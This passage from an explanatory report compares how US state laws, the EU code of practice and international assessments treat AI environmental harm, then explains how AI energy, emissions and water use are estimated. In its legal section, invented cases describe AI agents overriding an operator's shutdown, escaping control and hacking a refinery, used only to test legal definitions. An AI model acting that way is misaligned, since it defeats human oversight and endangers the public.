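In the committee's version, as in the summary in Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, a catastrophic risk must involve one of the three kinds of conduct as well as the toll, which narrows the law considerably. The Future of Privacy Forum's summary instead lists the toll and the three kinds of conduct as four alternatives, which would make any model that contributed to 50 deaths a catastrophic risk.

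Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's guide, also lists exceptions for risks from publicly accessible information, lawful activity by the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

A few invented cases show where environmental events would probably fall:

- **Gas turbines at a data centre pollute the air, and more than 50 people die over several years.** This falls outside the definition. There is no single incident, and the model did none of the listed things.
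- **An AI agent running a chemical plant opens the wrong valve by mistake, and 60 people die.** The toll is high enough, but an honest mistake is not a cyberattack or any of the listed crimes. If the agent stayed within its operator's control, the accident is probably outside the definition.
- **The same agent overrides the operator's attempt to shut it down, and the release follows.** This could count, because the agent evaded its user's control.
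- **An agent hacks a refinery without human oversight and causes a fire that destroys $2 billion of property.** This could count as a cyberattack, and the pollution would be part of the same incident.
- **A chatbot gives a terrorist group expert help in releasing a chemical weapon into a reservoir, and hundreds fall seriously ill.** This could count, unless the group could have found much the same information in public.
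- **An agent escapes control and causes a spill that kills every fish in a remote river but injures nobody.** The conduct is on the list, but the toll probably is not high enough. Damage to nature counts only as far as it is also damage to property.

Better estimates of deaths or costs would not bring AI's environmental footprint under SB 53, even if they showed that it is large. Legislators would have to change the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which requires a single incident and listed conduct.

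New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has a similar purpose. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that would bring it closer to California's law.

The June text concerned "critical harm", which meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property. The harm had to come from either a CBRN weapon or an AI model acting without meaningful human intervention. In the second case, the model's conduct had to be something that, if a person did it, would be a crime under the state's penal law involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

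This wording required more victims than California's but covered more kinds of conduct. Suppose the agent at the chemical plant ignored an obvious danger rather than making an honest mistake. A prosecutor might call that recklessness in a human, so it could have counted in New York if the toll was high enough, but recklessness alone is not on California's list. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the New York proposal was also narrower because it required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities.

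The June text would have excluded the environmental footprint for much the same reason as California's, because drawing power from the grid involves neither a weapon nor a crime committed by a model.

### The European Union's two lists

The EU's AI Act sets three conditions for a systemic risk, none of which requires a minimum number of deaths. The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. It must have a significant effect on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through the chain of businesses that build on the models.

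Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet the Act's requirements. The code's Safety and Security chapter, published in July 2025, applies to models with systemic risk. Appendix 1 of the chapter starts with the same broad types of risk as the Act, from public health to society as a whole, and gives the environment as one example of what those risks may affect. A developer that signs the chapter should therefore consider environmental risks when it draws up its initial list.

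The appendix later lists four risks that every signatory must assess for every such model: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Environmental risks are not on the list. An environmental risk receives the full assessment only if the developer concludes that it meets the definition of a systemic risk for that model.

The footprint is hard to link to high-impact capabilities because total power use depends heavily on how many people use a model. Lawyers and researchers disagree about whether it can still qualify as a systemic risk, and the Act deals with energy documentation separately. Environmental harm caused by AI behaviour can qualify more easily. The Act's recitals mention major accidents as a possible effect of systemic risks, so a developer could consider the valve at the chemical plant even though nobody used a weapon.

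The environment was never on the code's short list of risks to assess in every case, so it was not dropped late in the drafting because of lobbying or simplification. The first draft, in November 2024, listed six risks, which were early versions of the present four plus the automation of AI research and large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, in March 2025, only the four remained.

Companies have organised their compliance around those four risks. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how it meets both the Californian law and the EU code. It lists cyber offence, CBRN risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. METR (2025) hosts a marked-up revision of another developer's framework, which lists the same four as its "primary risk categories". Anthropic's separate compliance framework for California covers cyber offence, CBRN threats, sabotage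 and loss of control. Cyber offence is not among the four thresholds in the company's own policy.

Anthropic extended its coverage when a law defined a risk that it had treated as secondary in its voluntary policy. A legal duty to assess environmental harm could have a similar effect, but the broad wording of the EU's appendix leaves much more to the developer's judgement than it would if environmental harm were on the short list.

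### The international assessments

Scientific assessments don't set thresholds, so they are freer to include the environment. The first full International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, had a section on it under systemic risks, together with job disruption, market concentration, privacy and copyright.

The 2026 edition has a narrower scope and does not assess environmental risk, so the 2025 report remains the series' fullest treatment of it. Bengio and colleagues kept a group of systemic risks, but it now contains effects on jobs and human autonomy. Both come from widespread use, as the environmental footprint does, but they also depend on what the models can do. For example, a model can replace an accountant only if it is good at accounting.

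The United Nations has taken a broader approach. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess the technology's opportunities, risks and impacts. Its preliminary report of July 2026 covers environmental implications. The panel's remit is wide enough that it could discuss AI's environmental footprint without first deciding whether the footprint was catastrophic or specific to advanced capabilities.

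The table brings these documents together. The last column gives the main condition that environmental harm by AI behaviour would have to meet.

| Document | Footprint | Environmental harm by AI behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (2026) | No threshold | Through chemical or biological weapons, sabotage or automated research |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | No tracked category | Through a tracked capability, with thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
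| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (2026) | No risk area | Through weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, misalignment or automated research |
| Meta, Microsoft and Amazon frameworks (2025) | No category | Through weapons, cyberattacks and, at Microsoft and Amazon, autonomy or automated research |
| California, SB 53 | Excluded by the definition | Single incident, listed conduct, and more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage |
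| New York, RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | Excluded by the definition | Weapon or crime-like conduct, and at least 100 casualties or $1 billion in damage |
| EU code of practice, Safety and Security chapter | Environment named for consideration, but not on the mandatory list | Through the four mandatory risks, or another risk that the developer finds to be systemic |
| International AI Safety Report 2025 | Covered | No threshold |
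| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Outside its scope | No threshold |
| UN scientific panel, preliminary report (2026) | Environmental implications covered | No threshold |

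## How are AI's energy use and emissions measured, and why do the figures differ?

Researchers estimate the emissions from running AI by multiplying the electricity the equipment uses by the emissions from generating each unit of electricity. Published estimates of the electricity used for one chatbot answer range from about 0.25 to 40 watt-hours. Part of the gap reflects real differences between models and tasks. Most of the rest arises because researchers disagree about what to count and have to guess at figures that developers don't publish.

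### The basic calculation

The usual formula is:

> Emissions = equipment power × time × PUE × carbon intensity + a share of embodied emissions

Power in kilowatts multiplied by time in hours gives energy in kilowatt-hours (kWh). PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is a data centre's total energy divided by the energy that reaches its computing equipment, so a PUE of 1.1 means cooling and other overheads add 10%. Carbon intensity is the amount of greenhouse gases emitted per kWh, in grams of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO₂e), which converts other gases into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. The last term assigns to the job part of the emissions from making the hardware.

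*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's computers used about 0.22 watt-hours (Wh) on a typical Gemini text prompt in May 2025, as much energy as a 1,000-watt heater uses in 0.8 seconds. Google's data centres have an average PUE of 1.09, which brings the total to 0.24 Wh. After counting its clean-energy contracts, Google puts the carbon intensity of its electricity at 94 grams per kWh, so the electricity for one prompt causes about 0.023 grams of emissions. Hardware manufacturing and other sources outside the purchased electricity add 0.010 grams, for a total of 0.033 grams, which Google rounds to 0.03.

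Google cannot directly measure the energy used by one prompt, because a machine handles many at once. Elsworth and colleagues therefore added up the energy used by all the machines assigned to a model over a day or longer, and divided the total by the number of prompts.

The same formula works for training. In *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, gives a power density of about 130 kilowatts for a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Suppose a developer trains a model on 100 of these racks for 100 days, and each rack draws 100 kilowatts on average.

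1. The racks together draw 10,000 kilowatts.
2. Over 2,400 hours they use 24 million kWh.
3. With a PUE of 1.1, the data centre uses 26.4 million kWh.
4. At 345 grams per kWh, the average for the grids that supplied Google's data centres in 2024, the electricity causes about 9,100 tonnes of emissions.
5. At the same carbon intensity, the electricity for a Gemini prompt would cause about eight times the emissions that Google attributes to hardware and other sources. The same ratio would add about 1,100 tonnes here.

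The estimate depends on each input. The IEA reports a PUE of 1.5 to 1.7 for older data centres, and at 1.6 this run would need 38.4 million kWh. The average power draw is also hard for an outsider to guess, because chips alternate between intense calculation and slower periods in which they exchange data. Any failed runs and earlier experiments would add to the total.

### What counts as the energy of one prompt

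The accelerators used 0.14 Wh, or 58%, of Google's 0.24 Wh. Ordinary processors and memory used another 0.06 Wh. Idle machines, which Google keeps ready in case traffic surges or other machines fail, used about 0.02 Wh, or about 10% of the total. Data-centre overheads also used about 0.02 Wh. A company with fewer users or less predictable traffic might need more spare capacity per prompt.

Many earlier studies counted only the accelerators and ran them close to full capacity. Elsworth and colleagues imitated that approach by counting only accelerator energy in the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres. They got 0.10 Wh, less than half their full figure for the same service in the same month.

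Measurements also differ in batching, which means processing several requests together. Batching greatly reduces the energy per answer because the chips do more useful work in the same time. The AI Energy Score, a public benchmark, runs one request at a time so that models are easier to compare. Another benchmark, ML.ENERGY, is meant to reproduce the batching of a commercial service. According to Elsworth and colleagues, two ways of measuring Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) gave about 580 and 3,600 prompts per kWh, or about 1.7 Wh and 0.28 Wh per prompt.

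Most of the estimates in the table below come from Elsworth and colleagues' review of earlier work. The highest, for OpenAI's GPT-5, is an outside estimate that Fast Company Middle East cites.

| Model | Energy per prompt | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | 4 Wh | Measured on accelerators, processors and memory, without batching |
| GPT-3.5 (2023) | about 3 Wh | Calculated from hardware specifications and assumed prompt lengths |
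| LLaMA 65B (2023) | about 0.3 Wh | Measured on accelerators only |
| GPT-4o (2025) | about 0.3 Wh | Calculated from an assumed model size and newer hardware |
| ChatGPT, average (2025) | 0.34 Wh | Stated by OpenAI's chief executive, with no method |
| Gemini, median (2025) | 0.24 Wh | Measured in service, with idle machines and overheads |
| GPT-5 | up to 40 Wh | Outside estimate without internal data |

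The agreement of several figures near 0.3 Wh is weaker evidence than it looks, because the LLaMA figure leaves out cooling and idle machines, the GPT-4o figure depends on a guess about the model's size, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell what the ChatGPT average includes. The IEA also cites a Microsoft Research estimate with a median of 0.34 Wh for models of more than 200 billion parameters. Together, these figures make it plausible that a short text answer from a large commercial service took a few tenths of a watt-hour in 2025, but they can't be used to rank the companies.

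Comparisons of emissions are harder still. Mistral, a French developer, reported 1.14 grams of CO₂e for a typical answer of 400 tokens, about 300 English words. That is nearly 40 times Google's figure. But Mistral's figure comes from a life-cycle assessment, and the two companies also use different models and sources of electricity, so the ratio doesn't show that Gemini is 40 times cleaner.

Critics of Google's study have focused on what it omits. In *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, Mytton points out that Google leaves out external networks and users' devices, and treats the networks inside its data centres as negligible without publishing an upper limit. Mytton considers training and data storage major omissions for anyone who wants the full life-cycle impact, but acknowledges that everyday use matters more as models do more computing before they answer.

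Elsworth and colleagues exclude outside networks and people's phones because Google does not control them. This is sensible for a company that wants to improve its own efficiency, but an estimate of AI's whole footprint would have to include them.

### Typical prompts and expensive ones

Google reports a median energy use per prompt, which it calculates by ranking models rather than individual prompts. Elsworth and colleagues worked out the average energy per prompt for each model behind Gemini and ranked the models by that average. With all prompts placed in the order of their models, they reported the average for the model that handled the middle prompt.

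The reported figure is a median because a small number of very demanding prompts, or prompts to rarely used models, can pull the mean up sharply. The median is therefore a fair guide to how much electricity an ordinary question uses, but a poor basis for calculating total use.

Suppose a service receives 100 prompts. A small model answers 60 of them at 0.2 Wh each, a larger one answers 30 at 0.5 Wh each, and a third answers the ten hardest at 10 Wh each. The median is 0.2 Wh and the mean is 1.27 Wh. Multiplying the median by the number of prompts would leave out about five-sixths of the electricity, most of which goes to the ten hardest prompts. Elsworth and colleagues give no mean for Gemini, so readers cannot tell how far the median is from the mean at Google.

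The energy used by the median prompt can also fall quickly when a company moves ordinary users to a smaller model. Elsworth and colleagues found that it fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025, which implies that it started at about 8 Wh. They attribute a 23-fold reduction to better models and a 1.4-fold reduction to fuller use of the machines.

This is much faster than the general trends the IEA describes. Leading AI chips have improved their performance per watt by 30–40% a year, and the computing needed to reach a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. Together these trends would cut energy use to roughly a quarter in a year. Much of the remaining reduction probably came from fuller batches and from small models, such as Gemini Flash, that Google trains with the help of larger ones. The saving is real, but part of it may come from a different model answering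 the typical prompt.

People are giving AI more demanding work. Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer, and every extra token takes energy. Agents call a model many times for one task, and users attach documents and images that the model must also process.

The IEA estimates that video generation, reasoning and agent tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as simple text generation. If a simple prompt takes 0.24 Wh, a task that needs 500 times as much energy takes 120 Wh, more than a typical television uses in an hour. Generating a high-resolution image may take about ten times as much energy as a short text answer.

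The agency's 2026 figures for agents are estimates, not measurements of commercial products. Its analysts took benchmark results for an open model with 70 billion parameters and scaled them up to represent an agent that calls the model four to six times per task. They made separate estimates with reasoning switched on and off, because reasoning made a large difference. They counted only the accelerators' electricity and warned that the results indicate only an order of magnitude.

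Those assumptions could make the estimates too high or too low. The benchmark runs are less efficient than a commercial service, which would make the estimates too high. But an agent that spends hours on a programming job may call its model far more than six times, and it also uses ordinary processors when it runs programs. The per-prompt figures from Google and OpenAI date from 2025 and, as the IEA notes, are probably already out of date for simple questions, and they are even less useful for estimating the energy use of a long agent task.

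### Training and everyday use

Early work on AI's carbon footprint concentrated on training. In 2019 Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum published estimates for several language models. Schön and colleagues still cite their estimate that a single training run of a large model can produce as many emissions as a trans-American flight. The figure that drew the most attention was far higher and covered an automated search for a better model design, in which a program trains and compares many candidates.

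In 2021 David Patterson and colleagues at Google recalculated the emissions of that search, which Google had run, and concluded that the estimate by Strubell's team was many times too high. Strubell's team had assumed typical hardware and an average data centre, but Google had used more efficient ones. They had also assumed that the search trained full-size models, but Google had tested the candidates on much smaller versions of the task.

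The correction applied to one unusual case and did not show that training in general has a small footprint. The original researchers had filled gaps in the published record with reasonable assumptions, as outsiders usually have to, and Google could correct them because it had the records. Patterson also co-wrote the Gemini study, so some of the most detailed figures on both training and use come from a company measuring itself.

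To compare training with everyday use, one can divide the energy for training by the number of prompts a model answers before its developer retires it. The 26.4 million kWh used by the invented run above would add 0.26 Wh per prompt over 100 billion prompts, slightly more than Google's figure for answering one, and 0.026 Wh over a trillion. OpenAI reported 2.5 billion ChatGPT prompts a day in mid-2025. At that rate, 100 billion prompts take 40 days and a trillion take 400. Training can therefore account for most of a model's footprint if few people use the model or its developer soon replaces it, but only a small part if the model is popular.

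The IEA concludes that everyday use now clearly accounts for more of AI's energy than training does, but it does not give a percentage. The two are also becoming harder to separate, because developers run models extensively during training, for example to generate practice answers that they then score. One company might count the energy for this as training and another as use.

### Counting clean-energy contracts

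Google's figure of 0.03 grams per prompt depends on an accounting choice. Under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the most widely used standard for company emissions, a firm can calculate emissions from purchased electricity in two ways. The location-based method uses the average emissions of the local grid. The market-based method gives the firm credit for clean electricity it has contracted to buy, even from a wind farm some distance from the data centre.

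Google's location-based intensity for 2024 was 345 grams per kWh, and its contracts reduced the market-based figure to 94. Elsworth and colleagues used the market-based figure. With the location-based one, emissions from the electricity for a median prompt would be 0.083 grams instead of 0.023, and the total including hardware would be about 0.09 grams, nearly three times the published figure. If the developer of the invented training run used Google's market-based figure, the calculated emissions from its electricity would fall from 9,100 tonnes to about 2,500, with no change in the machines or the power they drew.

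Supporters of the market-based method argue that long-term contracts help finance new wind and solar farms, so the buyer should get some credit. But the data centre still runs on the local grid. On a still night, gas or coal plants may have to supply it, and a yearly average hides this. A contract with a wind farm that would have operated anyway also does little to reduce emissions. Under the location-based method, however, a company that pays for a new solar farm elsewhere gets no credit for it.

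The choice of method also affects the apparent trend. Between 2023 and 2024, Google's market-based intensity fell by 30%, from 135 to 94 grams per kWh, while its location-based intensity fell by 6%, from 366 to 345. About half of the 41-gram fall in market-based intensity came from additional contracts, and the rest from a lower average intensity of the grids that Google used.

Company totals can look contradictory for similar reasons. Elsworth and colleagues report that Google's market-based emissions from electricity fell between 2023 and 2024 even as its electricity use grew, while Schön and colleagues report that the company's overall emissions were 51% higher in 2024 than in 2019. Both can be true because the comparisons cover different years and the overall figure includes emissions from suppliers, such as chip makers and builders. Schön and colleagues also cite a 29% rise in Microsoft's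 total emissions since 2020, from the company's 2023 disclosures, and link it largely to the expansion of AI infrastructure. However, neither company's total shows how much comes from AI.

### Data-centre totals and AI's share

Estimates for the whole sector start with all data centres, which also store files, run websites and process payments. The IEA put their electricity use at about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh, each a billion kWh) in 2024 and 485 TWh in 2025, slightly more than 1.5% of the world's electricity.

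The International Energy Agency's projections of data centre electricity demand in 2030 have changed little. In April 2025 the agency expected about 945 TWh, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025). A year later its central estimate was 950 TWh. Its *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, raised this to roughly 1,000 TWh. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) links the new figure to the agency's Stated Policies Scenario, whereas the earlier ones came from its Base Case. Because the scenarios differ and the figures are rounded, the increase may be smaller than it looks.

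Other forecasters' totals differ from the IEA's even for past years. IANS's *Data center electricity demand to grow nearly 26 pc globally in 2026* (2026) reports an estimate of 447 TWh for 2025, 8% below the IEA's, and a forecast of 565 TWh for 2026.

Data centres' emissions depend on where companies build them and which power stations supply them. *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) summarises the November outlook, in which the IEA expects that by the end of the decade natural gas will supply about 60% of the electricity for data centres in the United States, coal nearly half of that for AI data centres in China, and renewable sources about 70% in the European Union. If data centres' worldwide electricity use doubles while their emissions rise by 70% from the same starting year, the average kWh will cause about 15% less in emissions than today.

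No one meters AI's share of this electricity separately. The IEA's model starts with data on server shipments from the market research firm Omdia, with a particular focus on servers with accelerators. The agency then estimates the consumption of "AI-focused" data centres, meaning those with large numbers of such servers. It expects them to use about 465 TWh in 2030, nearly half of the total. That is more than three times their consumption in 2025, which implies that they used less than 155 TWh that year, under a third of the 2025 total.

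This estimate covers one type of data centre, so it only approximates AI's share. Ordinary data centres also run AI models, and accelerators also do other work, such as scientific simulation. The estimate also depends on how heavily the servers are used. The IEA expects companies to add about 20 gigawatts of accelerated servers a year by 2030. One year's additions would use 175 TWh if they ran at full power all year, or 105 TWh at an average of 60%. Cooling would add to either figure.

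AI's share can vary considerably depending on how it is defined. Schön and colleagues cite a projection by the consultancy McKinsey in which AI accounts for about 70% of data-centre capacity in 2030. McKinsey counted AI workloads wherever they run, and measured capacity, the most power that data centres are built to draw. It expected total capacity of 171–219 gigawatts, equivalent to about 1,500–1,900 TWh a year at full power. Actual use is much lower because operators install servers gradually and rarely run them all at full power. McKinsey's percentage and the IEA's therefore measure different things.

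Server shipments are a firmer basis for estimating AI's energy use than announced projects. By January 2026, large users, mainly data centres, had asked to connect over 230 gigawatts of demand to the main Texas grid, whose record peak was 85 gigawatts. Many of those projects will never be built. Shipments count servers that already exist, and supplies of key parts limit how many more can be made. The IEA cites analysts who estimate that memory makers can support at most about 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year through 2027.

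The agency's 2025 analysis also included a highest case, in which data-centre electricity use tripled by 2030, with rapid adoption of AI and few supply problems. By April 2026 the agency considered such rapid growth less likely before 2030 because of shortages of memory chips, transformers and grid connections, but it saw more potential for higher growth after that.

### What developers have not published

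At the per-prompt figures companies report, prompts would account for very little of the sector's electricity use. The IEA considered a case with 10 billion AI queries a day, roughly the number of internet searches worldwide, at a generous average of 1 Wh each. These queries would use about 3.6 TWh a year, less than 1% of what data centres consumed in 2025. ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily prompts, at the 0.34 Wh each that OpenAI reported, would use about 0.3 TWh a year.

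Something other than short chats must therefore account for most of the electricity that AI-focused data centres use and for the capacity that companies plan to build. The IEA suggests that these other uses include training, video and image generation, agents, and business services that public usage figures do not cover. Recommendation systems and search engines also use AI, often without the user noticing. This fits the agency's view that everyday use now outweighs training, provided that most everyday use is not short chats. But no company that has published per-prompt figures has said how it will divide its planned capacity among these uses.

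Even the electricity use of whole companies can be hard to establish. The IEA estimates that Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet and Meta together used 110 TWh in 2024, 20% more than the year before. It had to estimate Amazon's share from the company's water figures. In April 2026, none of the four had reported its electricity use for 2025, so the latest company data were more than a year old, and the sector had just grown by 17%.

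Company reports also combine AI with a firm's other activities. A rise in Microsoft's total emissions could come from a new AI data centre, ordinary cloud storage or the construction of offices. Calculating the footprint of one AI model requires knowing which machines ran it, for how long and where. Marketplace's *California tries to track AI's environmental impact* (2026) describes many AI companies as guarding environmental information like a trade secret. Details of chips and running times could help competitors work out how a company trains its models, but an annual electricity total would reveal much less.

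The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard by researchers at Stanford and other universities, has asked developers to disclose the energy they use and the carbon they emit in building their models. With those two figures, Strubell's team would have had to guess much less. Energy use from everyday prompts is a larger unknown. To estimate it, energy planners would also need the number of prompts, the average energy for each kind of task, and the share of capacity that goes to agents and video.

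Academic research cannot easily fill the gap, even though energy and carbon dioxide account for 72% of the environmental studies in Luna Carmeno and colleagues' review. Researchers can measure only the models they can run themselves, which excludes the leading commercial ones. For those, they have to use developers' disclosures or estimates based on assumed model sizes and hardware, like those for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

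## How are AI's water use, minerals and waste measured?

Researchers estimate AI's water use by multiplying its electricity use by the water needed per unit of electricity, both to cool the servers and to generate the power. For minerals, they add up the mass of the metals in the hardware, counting scarce ones more heavily. For waste, they project how many servers companies will buy and how long the companies will keep them. These estimates are less certain than those for energy. Figures for the water used for one chatbot answer range from 0.26 to about 50 millilitres, and projections of the AI hardware that companies will discard in 2030 differ sixfold.

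### Cooling water and power-station water

Water withdrawal is the water a user takes from a river, lake or aquifer. Water consumption is the part that does not go back, usually because it evaporates. *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) divides AI's water withdrawal and consumption into three parts: cooling at the data centre, electricity generation, and the manufacture of chips and servers.

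Many data centres use cooling towers, in which some of the water evaporates and carries away the servers' heat. Minerals build up in the remaining water, so operators can reuse it only about three to ten times before they discharge it. With good-quality water, about 80% of what a tower takes in evaporates. Other data centres blow in outside air and add water only when the air is very dry or hotter than about 29°C.

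The standard measure of on-site water use is water usage effectiveness (WUE), the litres consumed per kWh of server energy. A lower WUE is better. Google's average is 1.15, and Li and colleagues give 0.55 for Microsoft's data centres in the United States.

Power stations usually consume more water than the data centres they supply. For each kWh, the average American power station withdraws about 43.8 litres and consumes about 3.1, although Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory puts consumption at 4.35. The basic formula is:

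> Water consumption = server energy × (WUE + PUE × power-station water per kWh)

PUE is included because the power station also powers the cooling equipment. Li and colleagues would add a share of the water used in manufacturing, but they could not find enough public data to estimate it.

Dry coolers work like a car radiator and consume no water on site, but they need more electricity. If they save one litre per kWh of server energy, and generating electricity takes 3.1 litres per kWh, they would have to use an extra 0.32 kWh per kWh of server energy to cancel the saving. That would push a PUE of 1.1 above 1.4. In Washington state, where Li and colleagues use a figure of 9.5 litres, an extra 0.11 kWh would cancel it. Whether dry cooling saves water overall therefore depends partly on how much water is used to generate the local electricity. The saving may still help a dry town if the power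 station is in a wetter area, but the extra electricity also adds emissions unless it comes from a clean source.

Choosing when to run training jobs involves a similar conflict. An operator who wants low-carbon electricity may run them at midday, when solar power is plentiful, but cooling needs the most water during the hottest hours.

### The bottle of water

The best-known claim about AI's water use, that ChatGPT consumes a half-litre bottle of water, comes from Li and colleagues. They estimated that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, consumed 500 mL for roughly 10 to 50 medium-length answers. A figure of one bottle per question overstates their estimate at least tenfold.

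"Making AI Less 'Thirsty'" bases its estimate on OpenAI's statement that GPT-3 used about 0.4 kWh to generate 100 pages, or 4 Wh a page. It applies that figure to a request with up to 800 words of input and 150–300 words of output. At Microsoft's US averages, cooling uses 2.2 mL of water per request (4 Wh × 0.55 litres per kWh). Generating the electricity uses another 14.7 mL (4 Wh × 1.17 × 3.14 litres per kWh, where 1.17 accounts for the data centre's overhead energy). The total is 16.9 mL, so a 500 mL bottle covers about 30 requests.

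| Location | On site | At power stations | Total per request | Requests per 500 mL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 0.1 mL | 7.0 mL | 7.1 mL | 70 |
| Texas | 1.0 mL | 6.6 mL | 7.6 mL | 66 |
| US average | 2.2 mL | 14.7 mL | 16.9 mL | 30 |
| Arizona | 6.5 mL | 23.4 mL | 29.9 mL | 17 |
| Washington state | 3.8 mL | 43.7 mL | 47.5 mL | 11 |

Power stations account for most of the bottle of water. Washington's figure is probably high because it has many hydroelectric dams, and Li and colleagues count the extra evaporation from reservoirs as consumption.

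The method has proved more reliable than the energy figure. Li and colleagues considered 4 Wh per request conservative because tests of a smaller model had used about 10 Wh. Companies have since reported much lower figures for short answers, including 0.24 Wh from Google and 0.34 Wh from OpenAI. With Google's figures for energy and cooling and the American range for power stations, the formula gives 1.0–1.3 mL per prompt, so a bottle would cover about 400 to 500 ordinary prompts. A single long agent task could still use a bottle or more.

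Li and colleagues projected that AI would withdraw 4.2–6.6 billion cubic metres of water worldwide in 2027, about half of the United Kingdom's annual withdrawal, but consume only 0.38–0.60 billion. The larger range often causes confusion. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (2026) calls it AI's "water footprint", a term that Li and colleagues normally reserve for consumption. A reader who took it to mean consumption would overestimate the water consumed elevenfold.

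### Google's 0.26 mL and Mistral's 45 mL

Elsworth and colleagues reported that the median Gemini text prompt consumes 0.26 mL of water. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive had given a figure of 0.3 mL for an average ChatGPT prompt, without explaining how it was calculated. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) gives a far higher figure of 45 mL for a 400-token answer, about a page of text, from its assistant Le Chat.

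The Google team counted only cooling water at the data centre. Mistral's life-cycle assessment, done with the consultancy Carbone 4 and the French environment agency ADEME, also includes electricity and server manufacturing, but not users' own devices. Two rough adjustments make the scopes of the two estimates more similar.

| Step | Google | Mistral | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published figures | 0.26 mL | 45 mL | about 170 |
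| Add power-station water to Google's figure, at US averages | 1.0–1.3 mL | 45 mL | about 35–45 |
| Remove 9% from Mistral's figure for manufacturing and other stages | 1.0–1.3 mL | 41 mL | about 30–40 |

The 9% comes from TechSpot's *How much pollution does AI create?*, which reports that developing and using the model accounted for 91% of its water consumption. That share covers the model's whole life, so applying it to a single answer is an approximation.

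The boundary therefore explains a factor of about five. The remaining factor of 30 to 40 must come from the models, the tasks, the efficiency of the two services, and local differences in cooling and electricity. Mistral Large 2, the model in the assessment, has 123 billion parameters, and Mistral found that environmental impact rises roughly in proportion to a model's size. Google's median prompt may go to a much smaller model and produce a shorter answer, but Google publishes neither the model's size nor the answer's length.

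The two companies' carbon figures offer a partial check. Mistral's 1.14 grams of CO₂e per answer is about 13 times Google's figure when both include local grid emissions and hardware. If their electricity were equally carbon-intensive, Mistral's answer would take about 13 times the energy, and more water per kWh or different accounting would have to explain the remaining factor of roughly three in the difference in water use. If Mistral's electricity were cleaner than Google's, the same carbon figures would imply a larger energy gap and a smaller unexplained factor.

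Only Mistral could settle this, by publishing the energy used per answer. In *Mistral's new "environmental audit" shows how much AI is hurting the planet*, Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at Hugging Face, called the assessment "a great first step" but noted that it left out total energy use and important details of the method. Elsworth and colleagues nevertheless compared their figure with Mistral's 45 mL and Li and colleagues' 50 mL, and described theirs as orders of magnitude lower. Their figure is still lower after adjusting for the water used by power stations, but by much less.

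### Dry basins and hot days

A study involving the University of Oxford's Environmental Change Institute forecasts that AI servers in the United States will have a water footprint of 731–1,125 million cubic metres a year by 2030. A national total helps to show the industry's growth, but not whether any particular river or town will run short. A GPT-3 request in Washington state consumed more water in total than one in Arizona, but the Arizona request used more of its water on site, and that water is harder to replace in a desert.

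Some researchers correct for this by multiplying each litre by a factor that is higher where water is scarce. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* cites an estimate for American data centres of all kinds in which the West and Southwest have roughly 20% of the servers but about 70% of the scarcity-weighted footprint. On those figures, an average server there has about nine times the weighted footprint of one elsewhere in the country. Without the weighting, the two regions' share of the national total would be far smaller.

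Even where water is plentiful, the pipes may be too small. Microsoft requested up to 0.7 million gallons (2.6 million litres) a day for a data centre in Wisconsin, although average use was 23,000 gallons (87,000 litres) a day, according to *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026). The requested peak is 30 times the average, compared with 1.5 to 2.5 times for typical users of public water. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026) explains that data centres need the most water on the hottest days of the year, so the utility has to build treatment works, pumps and pipes that can meet that demand, even if the equipment stands mostly idle for the rest of the year.

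A company may request more water than it expects to use, so the Wisconsin request could exaggerate the swing. Records of actual use in West Des Moines, Iowa, show a smaller but still unusual swing. Large data centres there used 4.3 times their monthly average in the busiest month, which implies that they used at least 6.45 times their daily average on the busiest day. A yearly WUE figure doesn't show these peaks. Microsoft's average for Iowa is only 0.14 litres per kWh, one of the lowest in Li and colleagues' American data.

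Data centres evaporate 70–90% of the water they take, compared with 5–15% for homes, so a smaller share reaches treatment plants and people downstream.

Fewer than a third of data-centre operators measure water usage effectiveness (WUE), which leaves many towns negotiating without good figures. California recently passed two laws requiring more information about data centres' water use. *Next steps towards clarity on data center water use* (Kiparsky, 2026) calls the laws "great progress".

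### What is in an A100

The most detailed public inventory of an AI chip covers Nvidia's A100, released in 2020 and widely used to train language models. For *From FLOPs to Footprints*, Falk, Corrêa and colleagues (2025) took one card apart, ground up the pieces, dissolved samples in acid and measured the elements in them, finding 32.

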